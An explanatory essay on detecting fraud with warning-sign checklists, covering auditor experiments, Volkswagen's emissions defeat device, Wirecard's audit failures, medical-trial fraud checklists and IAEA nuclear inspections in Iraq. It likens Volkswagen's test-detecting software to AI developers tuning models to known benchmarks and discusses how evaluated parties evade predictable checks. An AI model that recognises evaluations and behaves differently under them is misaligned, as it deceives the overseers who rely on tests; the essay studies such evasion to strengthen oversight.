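Auditors don't seem to reason this way without help. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes an experiment in which people playing auditors divided their effort among several accounts. Without prompting, they concentrated on the accounts that looked risky. When prompted to consider what managers expected and how managers would respond, they did more work in total and put almost all of the extra work into the "low-risk" accounts. In a similar game, people playing managers falsified the low-risk accounts more often, so this would have been a sensible response to them.

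Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, gave practising auditors a case with a high risk of fraud. A panel of fraud experts had identified the most effective changes to the audit plan. Strategic reasoning and group brainstorming each led auditors to make more effective changes, but using both was not significantly better than using either alone. An audit firm could therefore get much of the benefit from the cheaper method, which may be asking one auditor a few questions.

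*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification* (Simon, 2008) tested a related prompt on 85 auditors, using a modified version of the fraud case from Asare and Wright's checklist experiment. All the auditors received the same list of red flags and financial ratios. Some also had to write down up to three goals that might lead management to commit fraud, and link the red flags and ratios to each goal. For example, a manager who wants to keep profits rising might give risky customers more credit to increase sales, and then understate how many will fail to pay.

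The auditors who did this named an average of 2.26 ways of committing fraud that matched the real case, compared with 1.61 for the others. Both groups named about four ways in total, so the difference did not come from listing more suspicions. Auditors who named more of the relevant methods also planned more checks that would have exposed the fraud. These results are better than those of the ordinary checklist in Asare and Wright's experiment, and they suggest that signs are more useful when auditors use them to work out what a particular manager might do.

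The prompt added about ten minutes to a 36-minute task, and 48% of the prompted auditors' suspicions were still irrelevant to the fraud. This experiment, like Asare and Wright's, used only a fraud case, so it can't measure false alarms.

Following prompts can also become routine. In an experiment in *Audit plans and fraud risk*, auditors choosing their own plan kept last year's unless they were prompted to change it. When the case materials prompted them to use an unconventional plan, they did so whether or not the risk of fraud justified it. Auditors advising someone else thought more carefully. This suggests that audit teams could ask a colleague from outside the team to review the plan.

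### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen designed its cars to evade a known emissions test. US regulators measured a new car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule was public, so every manufacturer could prepare for the test, much as an AI developer can tune a model to a known benchmark. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, was 0.07 grams per mile.

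According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In an official emissions test, the car runs on rollers, so nobody needs to steer, and it follows set speeds closely. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. In normal driving it made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

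Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. In the agreed statement of facts, it admitted that its staff had used the software because they could not design a diesel engine that met the new US limits and attracted enough buyers. The engineers later added the steering-wheel check because they suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system.

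Researchers exposed the gap by measuring the cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

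Emissions can differ between the laboratory and the road for innocent reasons, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found their emissions still too high. When the state and federal regulators refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had designed its cars' software to recognise the test. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

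Several warning signs were visible earlier. In 2011, researchers at the European Commission reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on European roads than the limits allowed. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled US charges over engines that met the limits in the official test but exceeded them on the highway, so regulators knew the method existed. Volkswagen's 2009 Jetta also met the American limits without the tank of urea solution that BMW and Mercedes used to clean their exhaust.

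Together, these signs gave regulators good reason to measure a few cars on the road, though none of them proved much about Volkswagen alone. The European results covered several manufacturers, and a real engineering advance could have explained the Jetta. Regulators could have run the road tests years earlier, at little cost compared with the harm.

### Making a list harder to beat

Volkswagen's software worked because the test was predictable. After the scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under other conditions found in normal driving, but it did not publish the details. The IAASB similarly requires auditors to make the choice, timing and extent of their checks partly unpredictable. *Increase Your Fraud Auditing Effectiveness by Being Unpredictable!* (2006) offers 17 ways to do this.

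Unannounced visits also leave less time to destroy or forge documents. *How Surprise Audits Protect Against Fraud*, by the accounting firm KPM, reports that organisations with surprise audits had smaller losses and shorter frauds in the ACFE's 2024 survey. The audits may not have caused the difference, because organisations that pay for them may also have better controls in general.

Keeping part of the list secret works as well as a random draw at first. In the ten-places example, a manager who doesn't know which eight places are on a secret list has an 80% chance of choosing one of them. But the company's staff can see which records the auditors request, and a finance director may have worked for the audit firm. Once the manager knows the secret list, it is no better than a public one. A random draw is safer because knowing last year's draw doesn't help him predict this year's. The inspector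 can publish all ten places and the method of drawing them without making the draw easier to predict.

Signs that are expensive to fake can remain useful even when managers know about them. Simon cites Wilks and Zimbelman as reporting that auditors believe signs of attitude are easier to manipulate than signs of incentive. Being polite to auditors costs a chief executive nothing, but removing a large profit-related bonus from his contract would cost him money. This is a reason for caution about signs of attitude, which auditors tend to rate as the most effective. Tax payments also cost money to fake. If the tax rate is 25% and the auditor confirms payment with the tax authority, a company has to pay €2.5 million in tax to make €10 million of invented profit look real. Some managers would pay it, but the tax would limit how much profit they could afford to invent.

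Evidence from outside the company is usually the strongest remedy because managers cannot change it by changing their own records. At Volkswagen this evidence came from portable emissions-testing equipment, and at Parmalat it came from the bank. It is most useful when the auditor obtains it directly, because a manager who handles a letter can forge it. Outside evidence can be expensive or unavailable, so an auditor might use it for the largest risks and choose the remaining checks at random.

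### Why publish a list at all

A public list can prevent harm even if it never catches anyone. Suppose a manager could hide €10 million in any of the eight listed places but only €1 million in either of the other two. If he moves the fraud to avoid the list, the inspector will find nothing, but the fraud will be 90% smaller. In a study that measured only the hit rate, the list would look useless. The list doesn't reduce harm in this way if managers can hide just as much in the unlisted places, as Volkswagen could on the road.

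Publishing a list also lets outsiders test it and object to it. Walker could test the M-score, for instance, because Beneish had published it. West Virginia University's researchers could compare their road measurements with a known limit. If a list is secret, nobody outside the inspectorate can point out any items that are useless or unfair to honest companies.

Auditors may also be able to deter fraud by telling managers that they are reasoning strategically, without revealing what they will check. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) summarises research by Chezham Sealy and Chad Simon. Managers who knew that their auditors were reasoning strategically saw a greater risk of detection and were less likely to commit fraud than managers who thought the auditors would repeat last year's steps. However, they expected to put more effort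 into hiding any fraud they did commit. Auditors who announce this approach should therefore expect fewer frauds, but the remaining ones will be harder to detect, and they will have to follow through with checks that managers did not anticipate.

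## Acting on a sign once it is seen

An auditor who notices a warning sign and then explains it away finds no more fraud than one who never noticed it. Suppose a checklist flags 70 of 100 frauds, auditors properly follow up half of those flags, and a proper follow-up exposes the fraud 80% of the time. They would catch 28 frauds. A checklist that flagged 90 frauds would raise the total to 36 with the same follow-up, but properly following up 90% of the original checklist's flags would raise it to about 50.

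### Five years of warnings at Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30 index of leading German shares. It referred some merchants to three partner companies, which processed their card payments, and it counted the merchants' fees as its own revenue. The partners supposedly paid much of what they owed Wirecard into escrow accounts in Asia, where a trustee held the money as security against losses. In June 2020 Wirecard became insolvent after admitting that €1.9 billion in these accounts did not exist. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), half of its stated revenue did not exist either.

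Many people had received warnings by then. The table draws mainly on two reports from 2020. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines*, by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, examined the German supervisors. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* is a special audit that Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned. The Indian case comes from Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. BaFin is the German financial regulator, and FREP was the panel that examined companies' accounts before BaFin became involved.

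| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Media and whistleblowers questioned the accounts | FREP was already examining the 2014 accounts but did not pursue the allegations thoroughly |
| By early 2017 | A whistleblower alleged false accounting in India and an attempt to bribe an auditor | A fraud team from EY, Wirecard's auditor, investigated, and EY approved the 2016 accounts |
| 2016–18 | International media reported further allegations | FREP did not select the 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to |
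| Spring 2018 | A whistleblower in Singapore made accusations about the accounts | Wirecard hired a law firm, which did not secure all the emails and accounting data |
| Early 2019 | The *Financial Times* reported on Singapore and the three partners | EY did extra work and approved the 2018 accounts; BaFin had FREP examine the 2018 half-year accounts, but not the partner business until October |
| October 2019 | The *Financial Times* questioned whether 34 customers were real | Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG |

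The newspaper had followed up its suspicions by contacting the customers. Eight of the 34 had shut down by the time their names appeared beside payments in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner that supposedly processed their payments. Wirecard said the names were old labels that now covered other customers. KPMG asked for a list matching the labels to the real customers from 2016 to 2018 but never received one.

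Martin Wambach, the special investigator for the German parliament's inquiry, and his team searched EY's working papers and 40,000 emails. He found that EY had missed indicators of fraud risk in the 2014 to 2016 audits and relied on executives' verbal assurances about key questions, according to the Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. In 2018, EY appears to have checked the partner revenue only indirectly, through letters from the partners and the trustee confirming what they owed or held. Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* cites a person familiar with Wambach's report, who said it listed about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps to uncover the fraud.

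With the benefit of hindsight, the inquiry committee concluded that EY had "seriously neglected" essential procedures (European Investors' translation). KPMG, writing before Wirecard's collapse, considered EY's extra work on the Singapore allegations appropriate. But the corrections that followed the investigations in Asia reduced Wirecard's 2017 revenue by only €1.5 million. EY had followed up the Singapore allegation but had not obtained bank evidence for the far larger sums in escrow.

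ESMA judged that BaFin and FREP both had enough skilled people on the case, so their failure did not come from a lack of staff. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but FREP did not give it enough detail to form such doubts. BaFin's team responsible for company accounts sometimes did not know about articles that had made Wirecard's share price fall sharply.

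In 2019, BaFin acted forcefully against Wirecard's critics, banning short selling of Wirecard shares and filing complaints against *Financial Times* journalists. According to FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a draft minority opinion by three opposition parties, Munich prosecutors had passed on to BaFin an unchecked story from Wirecard that the newspaper's staff wanted to bribe Bloomberg to join the negative coverage. The opposition parties had a political interest in blaming the authorities, but ClickOrlando's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021) also reports that the ban made Wirecard's claims of market manipulation more credible. Short sellers' financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but BaFin instead relied on Wirecard's account of its critics.

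### When the auditor asks management for proof

KPMG began its special audit on 31 October 2019. For the years 2016 to 2018, it could match €85 million of the partners' payments to statements from Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion that had supposedly gone into escrow, it had only the trustee's confirmations and no bank evidence. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered the company's inquiries.

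Other warning signs appeared during KPMG's work. Wirecard postponed interviews and delivered some documents months late. It also told KPMG it had no formal minutes of its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partners, but EY supplied minutes of those meetings four days before KPMG reported.

KPMG also wanted to see who had authorised a €50 million payment that Wirecard said had come from an Asian escrow account. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents, though he denied any part in the wider fraud. According to The Irish Times, police found that he had forged documents linked to this payment in early 2020, and that both KPMG and EY received them. Asking management for a missing document gives a dishonest manager a chance to forge it.

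Large amounts of data from Wirecard provided no better protection. KPMG received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its interim analysis found no material difference from the accounts. KPMG also received letters in which two banks appeared to confirm the escrow balances, but it did not treat them as conclusive because it had not yet heard directly from the banks' own confirmation offices.

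In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the partner revenue existed. Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, nevertheless said there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances", according to the NZ Herald. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenue had been verified by the standards of an ordinary audit. Eight weeks after KPMG's report, Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing.

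KPMG pointed out that a forensic investigation sometimes requires stronger evidence than an audit, which partly defends EY. But auditors commonly ask banks to confirm balances, and here the balances were large and the allegations were public.

### More of the same tests

Wirecard could be an extreme case. Experiments and inspections suggest that weak responses are common, even when auditors have identified the risk themselves.

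In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, Payne and Ramsay (2005) led some professional auditors towards a low rating of fraud risk and others towards a moderate or high one. They gave a third group no information about the risk, then measured how truthful the auditors in each group thought the client was. Auditors with a low rating were more trusting than those with no information. A higher rating made auditors more sceptical overall, but it made no difference among the more senior ones. Wrongly rating the risk as low may therefore do harm even among auditors who would gain little from a correct warning. The experiment measured beliefs rather than audit work, but Asare and Wright had found that higher risk ratings did not lead to better tests either.

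*Insufficient audit procedures in response to fraud risks* (2025), by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), covers 32 audits of accounts for 2022 and 2023, at 13 firms. The auditors had identified fraud risks in all 32, but in 23 they did not obtain enough suitable evidence about at least one risk. The AFM's press release, *Auditors need to adopt a more specific and in-depth approach* (2025), has the same count but gives the share as two-thirds, although 23 of 32 is 72%.

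| Audits | Reviewed | With shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| At firms licensed to audit listed companies, banks and similar clients | 12 | 6 |
| At other firms | 20 | 17 |

All 32 teams had spent time on fraud risks, but they often ran the standard tests they would have run anyway. One auditor concerned about bribery obtained a list of commissions paid to sales agents but did not examine the agents' contracts. Some auditors did not follow up suspicious entries, including entries with the word "kick-back" in their descriptions. Others argued that a risk was not really high instead of testing it more deeply. Thirteen audits had no adequate element of surprise, and in one case the auditor had announced which stock locations he would visit.

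The AFM deliberately chose audits with a variety of fraud risks, so the 72% figure does not apply to all Dutch audits. The AFM also did not claim that the audits with shortcomings had missed actual frauds. It found that the auditor's published report gave too favourable a picture of the fraud work in 10 cases, so a reader could not have relied on the report to tell good follow-up from bad.

One auditor in the review responded better. He listed everyone who had received only one payment from the client. The total was small, but he investigated the recipients whose names or countries suggested a risk of bribery.

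The AFM later reviewed 12 audits at six of the firms that audit listed companies and similar clients, and found that the analysis of fraud risks had improved. This is progress in noticing risks, but it doesn't establish that auditors now respond to them better.

### Who pays, and who gets the blame

The company under audit pays the auditor, and the auditor's staff need the company's managers to cooperate every year. In the opening example of 1,000 companies, seven out of eight flags were false alarms. An auditor who confronted every flagged client would usually offend an honest client and might lose the fee. Wirecard's board commissioned the Indian investigation from EY, so EY was investigating a client it could lose. AI developers have similar power over outside evaluators when they control what the evaluators may publish.

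Some conflicts of interest would remain without the fee. ESMA found that some staff on BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard-related securities, and that BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, although ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin.

Fear of legal blame can also discourage auditors from looking. In a 2010 experiment by Reffett, people judging auditors who had missed a fraud were more likely to hold them liable if the auditors had identified that fraud as a risk and investigated it than if they had done neither. Each participant saw only one version of the case, as a jury would, so nobody could compare auditors who had taken these steps with auditors who hadn't. In *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks*,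 Reffett (2014) found that either step alone could make auditors seem more negligent.

Whether this makes investigating a bad choice depends on how well the auditor investigates. The table uses invented figures for a company where fraud exists.

| Auditor's response | Chance of missing the fraud | Chance of liability if missed | Overall chance of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sign | 90% | 40% | 36% |
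| Investigate superficially | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Investigate thoroughly | 40% | 60% | 24% |

A thorough investigation protects the auditor best, but a superficial one leaves the auditor worse off than no investigation. Auditors who expect to lack the time or access for a thorough one therefore have a reason not to record the risk.

### A procedure for following up signs

Four rules would address most of these failures. The revised international fraud standard, ISA 240, requires only parts of them.

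| Rule | What ISA 240 (Revised) requires |
|---|---|
| Write down the response to each sign before the audit starts | Partly. Auditors must investigate inconsistent answers and documents that may not be genuine, but they design most responses after assessing the client's risks |
| Have someone outside the client's audit team decide whether to close a sign | No. The partner who leads the audit remains responsible for directing and reviewing the work |
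| Close a sign only with evidence from outside management | No general rule. The duties to investigate inconsistencies and doubtful documents do not specify where the evidence must come from |
| Review all the signs together at the end | Partly. Auditors must make an overall evaluation based on their procedures, but not specifically review every sign they closed |

The IAASB also counts allegations of fraud that come to the auditor's attention as suspected fraud. Under the revised standard, an auditor who read articles like those about Wirecard would have to treat their allegations as suspected fraud.

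Auditors who decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign have less room to explain it away. The check also feels less like an accusation, because the auditor can truthfully tell the client that every company with this sign gets the same check. For example, if a trustee holds a large share of the cash, the auditor writes to the bank at an independently found address. If someone alleges that customers are fictitious, the auditor contacts 20 of them, chosen at random so that managers can't know which ones to prepare.

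Such checks can be affordable despite the false alarms. If a bank inquiry costs €5,000, checking all 112 flagged companies in the earlier example would cost €560,000. If the inquiries exposed all 14 frauds among them, the cost would be €40,000 per fraud. An audit firm would have to set a higher threshold for acting on signs that take weeks of forensic work to check.

The person who decides whether to treat a warning sign as resolved should not depend on the client's fee. A partner from another office is more independent than the team auditing the client, but still shares in the firm's income. For the largest cases, a regulator would be more independent, if it has the power to demand documents and uses it.

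If Wirecard's auditors had needed outside evidence to close a warning sign, the main one would have stayed open, because they had no reliable confirmation from the banks. When such evidence is unavailable, the auditor should record the sign as unresolved and consider whether to give the accounts a clean opinion. A slow bank may sometimes hurt an honest company, so the rule should allow deadline extensions, but it should not let the auditor accept management's word instead.

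The final review matters because several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose 2% of companies are hiding something, and an auditor finds three independent signs at one company, each three times as common among companies that are hiding something as among honest ones. Any one sign raises the chance that this company is hiding something to only about 6%, and an auditor who considers them months apart may dismiss each in turn. Together they raise it to about 36%. The figure is lower if the signs share a cause, such as one uncooperative business partner who causes both missing statements and late documents, so the reviewer should ask which explanations depend on the same person's word.

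## Checklists for falsified medical trials and hidden weapons programmes

Medical journals and nuclear inspectors get most of their evidence from the people under suspicion, which is also why Wirecard's auditors failed. Researchers report the results of their own medical trials, much as AI developers report tests of their own models. A government secretly building a weapon controls the laboratories where the work takes place. Both fields have lists of warning signs, and in both, someone later examined the underlying records or sites and could see what could not be detected from the signs.

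### Three checklists for untrustworthy trials

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and compare the outcomes. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, so one invented trial can affect treatment in many countries. The published paper usually gives only averages and percentages for each group, and readers have to judge from these whether the trial took place as described.

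REAPPRAISED, the oldest of three well-known checklists, came out of one investigation. According to the Embassy of Good Science's *The REAPPRAISED checklist to identify flawed papers*, three researchers began contacting journals in 2013 about serious problems in 33 reports of trials led by bone-health researchers. They and two colleagues later turned their experience into a list of questions, with one group for each letter of the name. *The ‘REAPPRAISED’ checklist for evaluation of publication integrity* includes questions about whether the number of participants is consistent throughout a paper, whether any figures are duplicates, and whether the variation in biological measurements is surprisingly steady over time.

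The Embassy recommends applying the list whether or not anyone suspects misconduct. Routine use also shows how common each fault is in ordinary papers. Henley (2025) applied REAPPRAISED to a set of papers and found at least one fault in 41 of them, but 22 of the 41 had only one. A single fault is therefore weak evidence that someone invented the data.

*Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 items in seven groups. Mol and colleagues drew the items from a review of existing methods and from their own assessments of more than 300 trials in women's health. The warning signs include late registration of the trial in a public registry, implausibly fast recruitment, a long study in which nobody dropped out, and patient groups that match too perfectly at the start. The user rates each item as no concern, some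 concern or major concern. If most items are of major concern, Mol and colleagues advise a fuller investigation, including a look at the original patient data.

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) had the most elaborate development. The team started with 76 possible checks from earlier research and a survey of experts, and tried most of them on 95 trials from 50 systematic reviews. About four in five trials failed or possibly failed a check on whether their data were public. That check would have cast doubt on most trials, and the final list does not include it. The team then asked experts to score 69 checks for usefulness. A check passed if at least 80% of second-round experts gave it seven or more out of nine. Twenty-nine checks passed, and further meetings cut them to 21.

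Forty people tested the draft, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 93% thought their judgements were reasonable. This shows the list is usable, but people can be satisfied with wrong answers. Expert votes have the same weakness as the surveys in which auditors rated red flags, because few experts learn how many of their suspicions were right.

Wilkinson and colleagues also warn against measuring the list's accuracy by whether journals later retracted the flagged trials. Journals retract papers slowly and somewhat arbitrarily, so a flag may be correct even if the trial has not been retracted. Tests of fraud scores against SEC enforcement actions have the same problem.

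Like the auditors' lists, none of the three can prove fraud. Wilkinson and colleagues say that reviewers can rarely rule out honest error, and *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* makes the same argument about trials in spinal surgery. A reviewer deciding whether to rely on a trial doesn't need to settle whether a problem came from error or fraud, because an error that invalidates the results is just as misleading.

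### How far two users agree

In the TRACT pilot, users who assessed the same papers agreed on 65% of their yes-or-no answers. This figure overstates how consistently they applied the checklist, because people also agree by chance. If two users each answer "yes" half the time at random, they will agree on 50% of items, and 65% is less than a third of the way from 50% to perfect agreement. If each answers "yes" to only 20% of items, chance alone produces 68% agreement (0.2² + 0.8²).

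Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers apply INSPECT-SR independently and then confer, but they give no figure for how closely reviewers agree. Agreement figures do exist for a related tool, the Research Integrity Assessment, which pairs of assessors used to rate COVID-19 trials in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*.

| Question | Trials that both assessors rated | Ratings that differed |
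|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 206 | 5% |
| Authorship | 104 | 8% |
| Plausibility of methods | 104 | 35% |
| Trial registration | 198 | 37% |
| Ethics | 114 | 39% |
| Plausibility of results | 102 | 49% |
| Overall verdict | 206 | 31% |

Assessors nearly always agreed about retractions, which they can look up, but differed on half the trials when they had to judge whether results were plausible. Some of the disagreement was systematic. Experts more often had no concern about a trial's registration, methods or results, while beginners more often withheld judgement on the methods and results until they had more information. Training and clearer rules might therefore reduce the disagreement.

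Users of the same list also set different pass marks. Mol and colleagues did not set one for TRACT. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* accepted trials with a score of 8 or less and called this threshold arbitrary. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, rejected any trial with a major concern in even one of the seven groups. All 14 trials it assessed this way failed, mostly over registration, sample size or the main outcome. None of the 14 had supplied patient data. Of the eight trials that had, seven passed a different set of checks. Researchers with sound data may be more willing to share it, but reviewers cannot use a rule that fails every trial to decide which of the 14 to worry about.

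### What patients' records revealed

The best evidence on what such signs miss is Carlisle (2020), *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, which assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, Carlisle also had a spreadsheet with a row for every patient. He counted data as false if they were copied, impossible or wrongly calculated, and called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

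| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patients' records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patients' records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The 44% may include trials that were not frauds. Mol and colleagues describe the 26% as entirely fabricated, but Carlisle used "zombie" for incompetence as well as lying. The editors believed that the errors in two of the trials with false data were honest and fairly minor, and the journal later published those trials after working with their authors to correct them.

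A forger has few chances to make a mistake in a paper. The typical trial reported five measurements taken before treatment, such as age and weight, which for two groups meant about ten averages with their spreads. The typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Someone inventing a trial can make ten averages look right, but tends to copy blocks of numbers or repeat sequences when filling in thousands of cells by hand. Carlisle had edited one paper through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before he found that parts of its 536-row spreadsheet were copies. He noticed the copying only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight.

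Carlisle also used a statistical warning sign that can be checked using only the published averages. Patients are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should differ before treatment by about as much as chance would produce. He flagged trials whose groups were so alike or so different that chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, a threshold that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has also used.

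| | False data found (73) | No false data found (453) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the statistical sign | 12 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 61 | 440 |

The sign was correct for about half the trials it flagged, which is far better than the fraud scores did in Walker's tests. But it flagged only 16% of the trials with false data, and even that figure may be too high. In the first two years, Carlisle usually requested records from trials with suspicious averages, so he was more likely to find false data in those trials. A journal that asked for records only when the averages looked odd would miss most of the false data.

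Some papers did contain convincing signs of falsification, though such signs are rare. One paper reported 32 percentages, all based on even numbers of patients, and another had 21 wrong results among 23 statistical tests.

### Whether only suspicious trials were checked

Carlisle found more false data in the trials with records partly because, at first, he had asked for records from the most suspicious trials. Until early 2019 the journal requested spreadsheets only when something had raised suspicion, such as odd averages, copied text or an author's history. It then began routinely requesting them for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

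The change allows a fairer comparison. The figures below cover every trial from those seven countries, so they do not depend on which trials supplied a spreadsheet. They are calculated from the counts Carlisle published for each country.

| Trials from the seven countries | Trials | With records | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine requests | 184 | 13 | 12 (7%) |
| After routine requests | 126 | 108 | 50 (40%) |

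The overall rate of false data rose sixfold after requests for records became routine. If suspicion alone explained the original gap, the rate would have changed little, because routine requests would have brought in mostly sound trials. If 40% of the earlier trials also contained false data, about 73 did, and Carlisle found 12 of them. Seven of those 12 were among the few trials whose records he had.

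Suspicion was evidently also a poor guide to which trials had false data. Of the 16 trials that the journal selected on suspicion, eight (50%) had false data, compared with 44% of the trials from the seven countries that supplied records under the routine policy. Sixteen trials are too few for a precise comparison.

The comparison has weaknesses. Carlisle was the only assessor and knew where each trial came from. He acknowledges that his experience of false data from China and Egypt could have made him look harder at later trials from those countries, though the size of the gap is hard to explain by bias alone. He may also have missed some false data, since he sometimes found it only when he opened a spreadsheet for the second or third time. The 40% applies to submissions from seven countries to one journal, so it should not be generalized to all medical trials.

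Later work at the same journal fits this. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that the problematic trials were all single-centre trials and tended to have fewer authors, but that nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest. Registration was little help, since 93% of all the trials had been registered in advance. Bramley concluded that identifying a problematic trial often depends on patient data, which are frequently unavailable after publication.

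Requesting raw records from everyone before publication is better than relying on weak signs to decide who gets checked. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that, for nine months from June 2023, the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code from every trial it sent for peer review. For AI evaluations, the closest equivalent to a patient's record is the raw transcript of what a model did on each task.

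Raw records still take work to examine. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet, and missed the repeated sequences in another until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Forgers may also improve. Many who sent these spreadsheets probably did not expect anyone to sort the columns, and a computer can generate thousands of plausible patients without copying blocks of data. Mol and colleagues accept that a fabricator could write a paper that passes their checklist. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to deter more fakes than it helps to create, but say researchers still need to study whether fabricators could get around it, including by using language models.

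### How inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies such promises, regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found it accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider inspection powers. Within months its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years.

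The inspectors' main method was material accounting, which is like a stock count. They take the amount of material at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there now. If a plant started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 60 kg, it should have 90 kg. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, which could mean theft or a measurement error. Seals and cameras reduce the number of recounts and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, can also detect undeclared movements of material.

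The count needs a threshold for how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. This may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb requires 6 kg for a builder with little technical skill and 3 kg for an expert. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants, since a plant that handles 5,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 50 kg, enough for several bombs.

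The failure in Iraq had a different cause. The count covered only material that Iraq had declared, and Iraq fed its secret plants with undeclared uranium, so even a perfect count could miss the programme. Similarly, an auditor who counts the stock in every warehouse on a company's list will not find an unlisted warehouse.

There were signs elsewhere. In March 1990, for instance, British customs officers intercepted electrical components bound for Iraq that were suitable for nuclear detonators. But in practice, the inspectors' job did not yet include searching for secret sites. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote in 1995 that the IAEA had lacked both the political backing and the resources to do this before the war.

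### Strong, medium and weak indicators

The IAEA's reforms took several years. IAEA (2013) records that in 1995 its governing board endorsed the general direction of a programme to detect undeclared nuclear activities as well as check declared ones. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing agreements with governments, but others needed new legal powers. After a year of consultations, the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain equipment, and give inspectors wider access.

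To help analysts use the additional information, the IAEA and outside experts wrote a technical reference called the Physical Model. It covers every known route from raw uranium to bomb material and lists what each step would require or leave behind. These indicators include special equipment, ordinary equipment that also has a nuclear use, materials, training and research, and traces in the environment.

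The Physical Model starts from what a weapons programme needs, whereas most audit lists collect features of past frauds. It can therefore include routes that nobody has yet been caught using. Iraq had enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Analysts who looked only for methods in modern use could easily miss it. The Physical Model's approach is less suited to fraud, because making a false entry requires no special equipment.

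Each indicator has a strength, which depends on how specific it is to a particular nuclear process:

- A strong indicator is almost always a sign of the process, because it rarely occurs without it.
- A medium indicator often accompanies the process but has some other common uses.
- A weak indicator occurs in many unrelated activities.

A finished rotor for a uranium centrifuge, for example, would be stronger evidence of enrichment than high-strength aluminium, which aircraft makers also buy. A large electricity supply would be even weaker evidence.

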